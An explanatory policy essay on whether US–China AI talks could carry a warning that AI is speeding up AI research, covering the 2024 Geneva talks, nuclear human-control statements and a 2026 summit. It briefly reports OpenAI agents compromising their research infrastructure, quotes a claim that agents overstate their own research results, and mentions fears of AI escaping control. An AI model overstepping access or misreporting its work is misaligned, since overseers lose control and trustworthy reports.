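# US–China AI Dialogues as Channels for a Warning of AI Acceleration

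## What an acceleration warning is and what a channel needs to carry it

Most of the companies that build the strongest AI systems are in the United States and China, and people from the two countries discuss the dangers of those systems in both official and private forums. Diplomats from both governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI risk. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a new AI dialogue and a line for reporting AI incidents. Private forums include the meetings of Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023.

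Such a forum might have to carry an acceleration warning, which is a message from one government to another that AI systems are speeding up AI research enough to change how fast capabilities grow. There is no public record of any government sending one. A company's AI writing most of its code, or its new model setting a record on a test, does not necessarily justify a warning, because the warning concerns a rate of progress, which is harder to establish than either of those facts.

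### How AI speeds up AI research

AI researchers think of a change to how a model learns, code it, test it on specialized chips, study the results, and put the changes that work into the next large training run. AI systems now do part of this work, and each better model can do more of it. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement (RSI). Fortune (2026) describes the fear that it could lead to an "intelligence explosion," in which AI systems quickly advance beyond people's ability to control them.

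Speeding up some steps of the research cycle speeds up the whole cycle by less. If writing code takes half of a research project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 55% of its old time, so research moves about 1.8 times as fast. The steps that AI cannot shorten and the wait for chips soon take up most of the time.

*Research acceleration* (2026), an OpenAI post of September 6, gives figures from inside the company. Before June 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) ran for fewer hours in OpenAI's research organization than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. The median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computing a day. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, although its supply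 of computing power had also grown. OpenAI believes it now has an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Most of these numbers measure effort, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind them. People still set the priorities. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced, and over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI judges that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress" but gives no figure for how much.

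Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reached a more cautious conclusion a month later. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) first reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", where "end-to-end" means the whole process from idea to finished model. It then reports that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. AI writes over 75% of the laboratory's production code, and about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In its October 2026 coverage of the report, Decrypt added that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

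Then, in an interview published on November 29, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind its growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. His remark and the October finding can both be true. AI may help a great deal with designing, training and debugging a model while slower steps hold back the whole process, or something may have changed in the weeks between. An analyst in Beijing with only these two public statements could not tell which, and might reasonably wonder whether people in Washington could.

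Part of the difficulty is that accelerating AI research and automating it are different things. In its report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, Google treated them as separate capabilities, each with its own danger threshold. Google thought they would probably arrive together, but that either alone might raise some of the risks. Research can speed up sharply while people remain involved at every stage, and an acceleration warning would apply to that case as well.

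Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has published a direct test of whether AI can automate AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe asking AI agents to discover, unaided, a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. In that paper's technique, an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents' best efforts reached 15% of its performance gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. This is an early result on a single technique, so it is weak evidence of a limit on what agents can do, but it suggests that agents that save researchers a lot of time can still do badly when they run a research project alone. The article's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", is a fair caution to any official tempted to rely on a model's own account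 of its work.

A government looking for acceleration would therefore want more than counts of code and agent hours. The best sign would be a fall in the time a laboratory needs to make a given improvement with the same amount of computing power. Other signs would be a widening gap between a laboratory's internal and released models, or a lasting increase in the growth rate of a capability index. Companies hold nearly all of this evidence. OpenAI argues that the law should require companies to track their progress toward RSI publicly. Which agencies in either country could check such figures is a separate and difficult question.

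### Why a government might tell its rival

A government that learned of a sharp acceleration could have several reasons to tell its rival. The same thing may be about to happen in the rival's laboratories, and a warning would give its officials time to look for it and prepare. Some signs would probably leak out anyway, such as new guards at a laboratory or a model that its maker unexpectedly holds back, and without an explanation the rival might suspect a weapon. The Gemini 3 Pro report lists among its risks AI progress so fast that it strains the response time of human oversight and governance. Two governments that expected to need an agreement under those conditions would want to start talking early. A government that gives a warning is also in a better position to ask for one in return.

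### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort channels by how official they are. Track one means talks between governments, like the Geneva meeting of 2024. Track two means unofficial talks between private experts, some of whom have ties to their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), scientists' meetings that began in 2023, are track two. Track 1.5 mixes private experts with officials who attend in a personal capacity, as in the dialogue on nuclear weapons that the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, held with Chinese partners from 2004 to 2019. Officials in such meetings can test an idea without committing anyone to it. That is useful for most purposes but awkward for a warning, which is meant to have a government behind it.

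After official talks, each government usually publishes a readout, its own summary of the meeting, and the two may differ. The governments even use different names for the forum that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026. Washington calls it the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, and Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. (Since that month, the Trump administration has used "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general, not AI beyond human ability.) The difference in names is harmless, but differing accounts of an acceleration warning could leave one government believing that it had given notice and the other believing that it had heard a talking point.

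### Trust, access and continuity

Any channel, official or not, has to pass three tests before it could deliver an acceleration warning to someone who would act on it.

Recipients trust a channel if they would not take a warning sent through it for a bluff or a trap. Chinese officials could suspect that Washington was inventing a lead to frighten them into concessions, or that it wanted them to reveal their own progress in reply. How far a message should move them depends on how often the sender would send it if it were false. As an invented example, suppose Chinese analysts put the chance of a real American acceleration at 20%, and think Washington would send a warning 60% of the time if the acceleration were real. If they think Washington would send the same warning 30% of the time when there was no acceleration, receiving it should raise their estimate only to about 33%. If they think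 it would bluff only 3% of the time, the same message should raise their estimate to about 83%. Recipients have more reason to trust a channel when its users have something to lose by lying through it, such as a reputation built over years of accurate messages.

Access requires that the people who use the channel to send a warning know enough to make the claim and answer questions about it. That knowledge would start inside a company, and OpenAI describes even its own measurements as preliminary, so a diplomat reading from a card would quickly run out of answers. The message also has to reach people who make decisions. A scientist who hears it at a conference has to find an official willing to listen, that official has to find a superior, and each of them may soften the message or fail to pass it on.

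A channel has continuity if someone is available to receive a warning whenever it comes. Meetings alone rarely provide this. A forum that meets for a day twice a year, with no contact in between, has roughly a one in sixty chance of meeting during any given three-day period. Governments also often suspend talks to show displeasure, so a channel may be closed during a crisis, when a misread signal would do the most damage. Elections can disrupt contact too. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher, March 2028, falls in a US presidential election year, and a new administration would take office the following January with new people in many of the relevant posts.

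A channel can pass one test and fail another. Scientists who have known each other for twenty years may trust each other completely but have no way to reach a head of government at the weekend. A military duty officer answers the phone at any hour but may know nothing about AI.

### The specimen warning

The tests are easier to apply to a written example. The warning below and all its numbers are invented.

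> The Government of the United States informs the Government of the People's Republic of China that AI systems at one American laboratory now complete in three months a program of AI research that took the laboratory's researchers twelve months. United States agencies hold this judgment with moderate confidence. They expect the laboratory's systems to improve faster as a result, but cannot say for how long. They know of no accident or loss of control. The United States wants this message to reach China's leaders within 72 hours of the judgment. It will not share model weights or research methods. It asks the Government of China to confirm receipt and to name an official who can ask questions.

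The central claim is a fourfold speed-up, which a competent reader could begin to check immediately. If a program that took twelve months now takes three, all the work that AI has not shortened, including the wait for chips, must fit within those three months, so it made up at most a quarter of the original time. A Chinese specialist would want to know what work remains in those three months and whether the laboratory simply bought more chips.

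"Moderate confidence" could also be misread. In American intelligence usage, it means the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but is not good enough or well enough corroborated for a firmer judgment. Chinese readers without that background might take it for a polite "probably not", or for a hedge that lets Washington deny everything later. The refusal in the message covers both the methods behind the speed-up and the model weights, the numbers a system learns in training, which anyone with enough chips could use to run a copy.

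### Why news of an accident travels more easily

An accident gives both governments something to examine. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down the service in which it ran its training work. A government reporting that event could give the date, the system affected and the company's response, and engineers on the other side could check their own systems for the same weakness that day. The specimen warning instead contains a comparison of two speeds and a degree of confidence in that comparison. Analysts who agreed on all the underlying facts could still disagree about the ratio, because an agent that makes coding ten times faster may only slightly shorten the time to a finished model. The line the two governments agreed on in September 2026 is for incidents, and the laboratory in the specimen has not had one.

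News of an accident also embarrasses the sender, which is one reason to believe it. An acceleration warning instead tells the rival that the sender is ahead and that the lead may be growing, so it can sound like a boast or a threat even when the officials who wrote it meant neither. Evidence would make the warning more credible, but the most convincing evidence (the laboratory's name, the research program, the experiments before and after) is close to what the sender has just refused to share, and it would help the rival catch up.

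The recipients would also have little to detect on their own. Radar picks up a missile launch, and instruments in neighboring countries pick up radiation from a damaged reactor, but a change in how a laboratory uses its computers leaves much less trace. OpenAI's figures from August illustrate this. After the company restricted work on Astra, its strongest class of model, the computing power Astra used in the training work OpenAI analyzed fell by a further 59.2% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost, and the total hardly moved. An observer who could see only how busy the data center was would probably have noticed nothing. Outside confirmation of the specimen warning might have to wait for the laboratory's next models, which could come months after the 72 hours had run out.

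## The Geneva talks of May 2024

The US and Chinese governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. It lasted seven hours. The delegations had not met again when Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue two years later.

### From Woodside to Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold the talks on November 15, 2023, at an estate in Woodside, California. Their governments described the agreement differently. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the two presidents agreed to government talks on the dangers of advanced AI and on making it safer. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), the talks appear in a list of areas for "dialogue and cooperation", and Xi names AI beside climate change as a field of common interest.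 He also told Biden that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions were seriously hurting China. The United States had restricted sales to China of high-end chips for training AI since October 2022. The Americans therefore expected to discuss dangers, while the Chinese had reason to expect talks about cooperation and chips.

The one-day talks took six months to arrange. Officials discussed the agenda several times, according to *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (Han, South China Morning Post, 2024). In April, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed in Beijing to hold the talks, according to *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* (Martina and Hunnicutt, Reuters).

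A few days before the talks, American officials told reporters that they were not seeking a joint statement or particular results. They would not discuss technical collaboration or joint research on the most advanced systems, and their technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation". According to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’*, the officials seemed to be trying hard to lower expectations. They planned to exchange views on the technical risks of AI, and one official thought it worth opening a channel for communication.

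### Who was in the room

About nine officials from each side attended, according to The Japan Times (2024). The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) named the two leaders of the US delegation and listed the agencies on both sides. The Chinese foreign ministry's North American department posted its own account on social media, and the newsletter Geopolitechs reproduced it in Chinese and English.

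Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center chaired the talks for the United States. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff, and Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Their colleagues came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, the director-general of the Chinese foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, chaired for China. He was joined by officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration (which regulates online content and AI services) and the Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body. Six Chinese bodies shared about nine seats, so most can have sent only one or two people.

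These officials were mid-level, and Center did not hold ambassadorial rank, but they worked close to decision-makers. Chhabra was on the staff of the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and Wang Yi ran the party office that had sent an official to Geneva. In principle, a message delivered at the talks could have reached either president through few intermediaries.

Yang's post also shows that Beijing treated AI as a matter of relations with the United States rather than arms control. Asia Society's 2026 analysis, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, points out that China could have sent its arms control department instead of the one that handles US relations.

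Neither government listed its defense ministry or an intelligence agency among the participants. Neither listed a company, so the people who would notice an acceleration first were missing on both sides. The lists also included no body whose job is to test AI models. The US AI Safety Institute, then the US government's main model-testing group, was part of the Commerce Department and may have had someone in the department's delegation. China had no equivalent at the time. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutes that now does some of the same work, dates from February 2025.

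Accounts differ on how much the delegates knew about AI. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's NSC staff, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Washington sent leading technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls. Singer (2026) draws the same contrast in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. According to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, Rush Doshi, who negotiated for the Biden administration, blamed Beijing's choice of its foreign ministry over a technical agency for limiting the talks. Asia Society, however, describes a channel of generalists on both sides, with technical expertise "sorely lacking".

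This disagreement may partly be about who counts as an expert, since a diplomat would call an official with years of AI policy work an expert, while someone who tests models would call the same official a generalist. The complaint about Beijing is also somewhat overstated, because its delegation included people from the science and industry ministries, even though a diplomat led it. All of these accounts come from the American side, and McGuire and Doshi both served in the administration that ran the talks.

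### One meeting, two readouts

*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four attendees who said the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic, almost theoretical, and quickly turned to export controls. *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) reports that Chinese officials also proposed joint research and development projects, although the Americans had ruled these out in advance. An acceleration warning would fall under runaway AI, the topic the Chinese delegation was least willing to discuss.

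The two governments issued no joint statement, and each published its own readout. The readouts appear side by side below. The Chinese wording comes from the English version that Beijing posted on its government website, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

| Subject | Washington's readout | Beijing's readout |
|---|---|---|
| The event | A meeting on AI risk and safety | The first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
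| The mood | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Topics | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | AI risks, global governance and other issues of concern |
| Principles | AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy, and should benefit developing and developed countries | AI should put people first and be beneficial, safe and fair |
| International rules | Continue building global consensus around safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A global framework, with the United Nations as the main channel |
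| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and repression" on China in AI |
| The future | A need for open lines of communication on AI risk and safety | Both sides will keep implementing what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

Each government reported only its own complaint. The Americans' was about misuse of AI and the Chinese one about export controls. Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in their Associated Press report, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, that the White House did not say what misuse it meant. An American official had hinted at it before the meeting, telling reporters that China was rapidly deploying AI in its civilian, military and security sectors in ways that often undermined the security of the United States and its allies.

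According to China-US Focus, Beijing wants the UN to have a larger role in AI governance partly to keep the American government and American companies from deciding the rules, and it expects this position to appeal to developing countries that have no leading AI companies of their own.

The two texts are least detailed about what would happen next. Neither gives a date for another meeting, names a person to contact, or mentions any arrangement for urgent messages. Beijing's reference to a "first meeting" implies a second. But both sides promised to keep implementing the San Francisco agreement, which they had described differently in November.

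The Chinese foreign ministry listed the remaining topics as matters of concern to each side separately, but Geopolitechs translated them as issues of "mutual concern". The ministry's word for what Washington was doing to Chinese AI, *dǎyā*, became "repression" in CGTN's version, "pressure" in one Geopolitechs post and "suppression" in another. These are small slips in a press statement that nobody had to act on. A similar slip over "moderate confidence" in the specimen warning could change the meaning of the message, so the two governments would need to agree on a Chinese equivalent before using the phrase.

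### What observers made of it

People who welcomed the meeting mostly valued the fact that the two governments were talking. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called it vitally important for the two countries to begin frank discussions of AI safety (Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*). Manoj Harjani argued in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), published by Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, that the talks set a precedent and that meeting at all was a positive sign when relations were so tense. He also doubted that AI could be kept separate from the rest of the relationship and expected export controls to weigh on any later round.

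Others thought the two delegations wanted different things from the talks. In April the Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank, had written that the Americans mainly wanted to manage the development of high-risk frontier models, while Beijing preferred to discuss developing AI together. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Han that China joined such discussions to gain insight and influence, and to show that it was a responsible power willing to lead. An American official gave a similar reason for Washington's interest, saying the United States would have more credibility with much of the world if other countries saw it engaging seriously with China on safety.

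Both governments, then, were partly addressing third countries. A delegation can be satisfied with such a meeting even if neither side learned much, so the polite adjectives in the two readouts are weak evidence that the sides exchanged information. The best evidence that they did is in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, where Sullivan (2026) concedes that Geneva produced no significant results but says that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed further work. He does not say which areas.

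Michelle Giuda, a former State Department official who heads a technology institute at Purdue University, said in the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy's *Are U.S.-China Talks Accomplishing Anything?* (2024) that the measure of success was whether the United States could innovate faster and set the standards with its allies. She attached no importance to the meeting itself. On that view, an American acceleration is good news, and there is no obvious reason to share it with Beijing.

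### The second round that never came

For a few months a second round looked likely. Geopolitechs predicted one based on the tone of the readouts. On June 6 Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said that Washington wanted to continue, and that the governments could exchange information about how they align advanced AI systems with human values. This was the most specific agenda either government publicly suggested that summer.

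In late August, Sullivan met Wang Yi near Beijing. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) mentions only progress and next steps on the Woodside commitments, including AI safety. Beijing was more forthcoming in public, though neither government gave a date.

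No second round took place. McGuire calls Geneva the only such dialogue. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026), Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, dates the last official AI dialogue to May 2024. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, describes a two-year freeze. Biden and Xi issued their nuclear statement in November 2024, but Sullivan says it took more than a year to negotiate, so work on it had begun before the Geneva forum existed.

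The change of government in Washington ended the forum, as Harjani had warned it might. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and that they did not seem particularly interested. By April 2025, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) described the results of the bilateral talks as modest and the new administration as intent on promoting innovation and limiting regulation of the industry. The State Department abolished or let lapse the envoy's post that Center had held, so one of the two American chairs had no successor to deal with Yang Tao.

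Asia Society blames the collapse mainly on staffing. The diplomats and NSC officials who ran the channel had neither technical capacity nor authority over advanced models, so no institution had a reason to keep it going. This is plausible, but the effect of staffing is hard to separate from the new administration's lack of interest. The two governments also failed to hold a second round in the 251 days between the Geneva meeting and Trump's inauguration, although they had agreed to one in principle and largely the same officials were still in place. Their disagreement over the purpose of the talks, which is central to Singer's account, was enough to stall the forum before the election could end it.

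### The specimen warning in mid-2024

If American officials had reached the judgment in the specimen warning on Monday, July 1, 2024, seven weeks after Geneva, they would have had until Thursday to get it to China's leaders. The forum had no next meeting scheduled, and neither government had announced a contact point or a duty officer. Chhabra and Center had spent seven hours with Yang Tao in Geneva and could have called him. But Yang ran the department that deals with the United States, so an American diplomat with an urgent message might well have gone to him even if the Geneva talks had never happened.

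Yang's minister was Wang Yi, so passing the message up would have been easier than getting it understood. According to Asia Society, the foreign ministry lacks the technical capacity to judge such a claim and the rank to direct the agencies that might. Someone there would have had to choose whether to send it to the science ministry, the industry ministry or the Cyberspace Administration, and whoever finally read it closely would have had technical questions about the speed-up. Chhabra could have answered them only by calling the laboratory, and his government had already said it would not share research methods.

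Trust was the weakest point. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see a trap in any American initiative to limit a capability. The specimen warning has an advantage here because it does not ask China to limit anything. But it does ask for the name of an official who can put questions, and a suspicious reader could take that as an attempt to find out who in Beijing follows advanced AI. The message would also have told Beijing that the gap was about to widen, and it would have come from the government that was restricting China's access to chips.

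A recipient who thinks runaway AI is theoretical also starts from a lower estimate of its likelihood, so the same warning leaves them less convinced. Suppose the Chinese analysts first put the chance of a real acceleration at 5% instead of 20%, with the same invented figures for American honesty. If they expect Washington to bluff often, the warning raises their estimate to only about 10%, not 33%. If they expect it to bluff rarely, their estimate rises to about 51% instead of 83%. The Geneva delegation's reaction suggests that many officials in Beijing were nearer to 5% than to 20%, unless their indifference was a bargaining position. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, suspects that some of it was.

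There was suspicion on the American side as well. McGuire holds that Beijing sees safety dialogues as a way to acquire technology. An American official who shared this view and received the same warning from China would first have suspected that it was a way to ask for chips.

If the timing had been right, the Americans could have delivered the warning in Geneva, because the risks of advanced systems were on the agenda. They would have been speaking to about eighteen people from nine agencies, and the only public record might have been a line in one government's readout that the other government left out of its own.

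A White House with only three days to act would more likely have asked Sullivan to contact Wang Yi directly. When the two men met in August 2024, they noted the importance of their channel, which had been open for eighteen months. Sullivan left office the following January.

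## The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons and its 2026 successor

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on November 16, 2024, when Biden had 65 days left in office. Both were there for an Asia-Pacific summit. Their meeting lasted 90 minutes, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. They agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time the leaders of the two countries had jointly ruled out a use of AI.

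### What the presidents agreed in Lima

Biden and Xi signed no joint document. The White House published a readout, and Beijing published a formal readout followed by an overview from the foreign ministry's spokesperson. The table shows what each account lists as common ground on AI. Its sources are the White House text, the Chinese readout in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, and *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

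| Subject | Washington's readout | Beijing's readout | Beijing's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed" the need for human control over the decision to use them | The leaders "stressed" the same need | The leaders "affirmed" the same need |
| Military AI | Weigh the risks carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly | Nothing | Weigh the risks seriously and develop it prudently and responsibly |
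| Other AI risks | Address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety | Nothing | Deal with the risks of AI systems and make AI safer |
| Cooperation | International cooperation, and AI for good | The same | The same |

The nuclear sentence is the only agreed statement about a danger of AI that appears in all three accounts. It does not mention AI, and readers can tell that it concerns AI only because both governments put it in their paragraph on the subject.

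The 2024 Lima statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the work that leads up to it. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely signaled that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. People made every decision that night, but the information they had to judge came from a computer. Under the Lima wording, a government could leave detecting and interpreting an attack (early warning) and recommending a response (decision support) entirely to AI, as long as a person gave the order. The presidents also did not define "human control", so a leader who approved a machine's advice in thirty seconds would presumably meet the standard.

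The gap matters more for China than it once did. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is moving toward launching its missiles on warning of an attack, instead of waiting to absorb one. A leader with that policy has minutes to decide and depends heavily on the warning system.

For conventional weapons, the presidents asked only for prudence and responsibility, a standard that prohibits nothing specific. They arranged no inspections, information exchanges or later meeting to review compliance.

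### How the two governments got there

Washington wanted Beijing to make a promise that the United States had already made with Britain and France. In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the three countries committed to keeping human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to at least some of the early-warning and analytical work that the Lima sentence leaves out. In October 2024, as GZERO Media noted, the Biden administration explicitly barred agencies, in its national security policy, from using AI to remove people from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

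For two years, China did not join the three Western powers in committing to human control of nuclear weapons. Shortly before the Woodside summit of November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that Biden and Xi would pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear warheads, but they announced no such pledge. On May 2, 2024, twelve days before the Geneva talks, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment as the Western powers. American and Chinese experts were also discussing the question unofficially. That September, at a summit in Seoul, about sixty governments endorsed a text on military AI that included the broad Western wording on nuclear decisions. China did not endorse it.

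A few hours after the Lima meeting, a reporter brought up Seoul and asked Jake Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position. Sullivan declined to explain China's reasoning, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He said only that the two governments had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did, and he left the reporters to "fill in the gaps". He also said the negotiations had lasted more than a year, so they had begun around the time of Woodside.

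Part of the difficulty was that Beijing did not want to discuss nuclear arms control. China argues that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones and that it should not have to join their negotiations. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads, while the American stockpile was about 3,700. Washington had pressed for arms control talks for months, according to the news report *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide on nuclear weapon*. The two governments held one round of official talks in November 2023, but China suspended them the following July.

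Sullivan was careful to keep the Lima agreement out of that dispute. When the reporter asked whether he was talking about arms control, he replied that arms control concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. He placed the agreement under "nuclear risk reduction", meaning practices that help governments avoid mistakes and miscalculation. Both governments also reported the sentence under AI. This framing probably made it easier for Beijing to agree to human control, since doing so conceded nothing about the size of its arsenal.

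### Whether the sentence is worth anything

Sullivan's own remarks support a good argument against the agreement. He told reporters in Lima that he did not believe anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. If neither government intended to, each promised only to continue what it was already doing.

Neither government could check whether the other was complying. Inspectors would need access to some of a country's most secret computer systems, and the software could be changed after they left. A promise that nobody can check is weak evidence even of a government's intentions. Suppose, with invented figures, that American analysts are 90% sure that China means to keep people in control of its nuclear weapons. They think China would agree to the statement 95% of the time if it had that intention, and 80% of the time if it had the opposite intention, because it would expect to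 get away with it. Xi's agreement should then raise their confidence from 90% to about 91%.

Sullivan defended the sentence as a place to start. He emphasized the long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. On that view, the agreement was valuable because it showed that the two governments could agree at all. It also showed that a narrow sentence could succeed where broader proposals had failed.

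The best evidence for Sullivan's view is that China had rejected the Seoul text two months earlier. A government that thought such promises had no consequences would have had little reason to reject one. But the Seoul text dealt with many other matters, and its nuclear clause went further, so Beijing may have been waiting for a version that did not cover early warning. The long negotiation could mean that Chinese military planners took the wording seriously, or that Beijing was saving a minor concession for a summit that needed one.

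The sentence probably changed nothing in either country's nuclear command, but it showed that both leaders would endorse a specific limit on AI if it was narrow and matched what they were already doing. From the start, it was uncertain whether the agreement would outlast Biden's presidency. Sullivan said "No, obviously not" when asked if he had any assurance that Trump would carry it out.

### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

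Two years later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a broader agreement. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, on the margins of another Asia-Pacific summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's name for AI. He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

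Bessent's two phrases describe different agreements. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can already fire at an incoming missile without waiting for an order. A rule about any military decision might forbid that, but a rule about major military actions would not. Later in the interview, Bessent settled on the narrower version and said that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. "Involved" is weaker than the "control" in the Lima statement, because an officer who watches a system choose its targets is involved in some sense. Even so, Bessent's version would cover nuclear strikes and also conventional weapons, for which Biden and Xi had set no specific limit.

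Beijing's readout does not contain this agreement. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents the remark about human control as Xi's own statement rather than something the two presidents agreed, and its account does not mention military decisions.

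Wang Yi had said much the same thing four weeks before Xi's remark in Shenzhen. He told two American visitors, the columnist Thomas Friedman and John Thornton of the Asia Society, that China and the United States should develop AI together and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Xi's remark is therefore poor evidence that he accepted anything new in Shenzhen.

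American accounts of the conversation are not very consistent either. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasized their differences, reporting Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. Bessent had a reason to play up the conversation, because he was describing the achievements of a trip that Reuters judged to have produced few tangible victories.

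Beijing's silence does not prove that he was wrong. In Lima, the formal Chinese readout also left out military AI, but the foreign ministry's spokesperson confirmed in the overview that the presidents had discussed it and agreed on a sentence. Xi may have agreed with Trump in Shenzhen and preferred not to publish it. But Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. It is safest to treat the understanding as an American report of a conversation.

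### The declaration with Putin

On the same day, Trump and Xi also met Russian President Vladimir Putin, and the three leaders issued a short declaration reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four numbered points, none of which mentions AI. The point on nuclear risk would have been an obvious place to repeat the Lima sentence on human control and add Russia's commitment to it. Russia may have objected, or perhaps nobody suggested it.

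The leaders also gave no date for the dialogue. They announced no arms control talks, which Trump has long wanted and China has consistently rejected. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration's decisions. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, welcomed the reaffirmation but told Reuters, "We need much more than rhetoric."

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in November 1985, and the five nuclear powers on the UN Security Council used it again in the *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (White House, 2022). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, mocked the Shenzhen text for recycling "an ancient vow".

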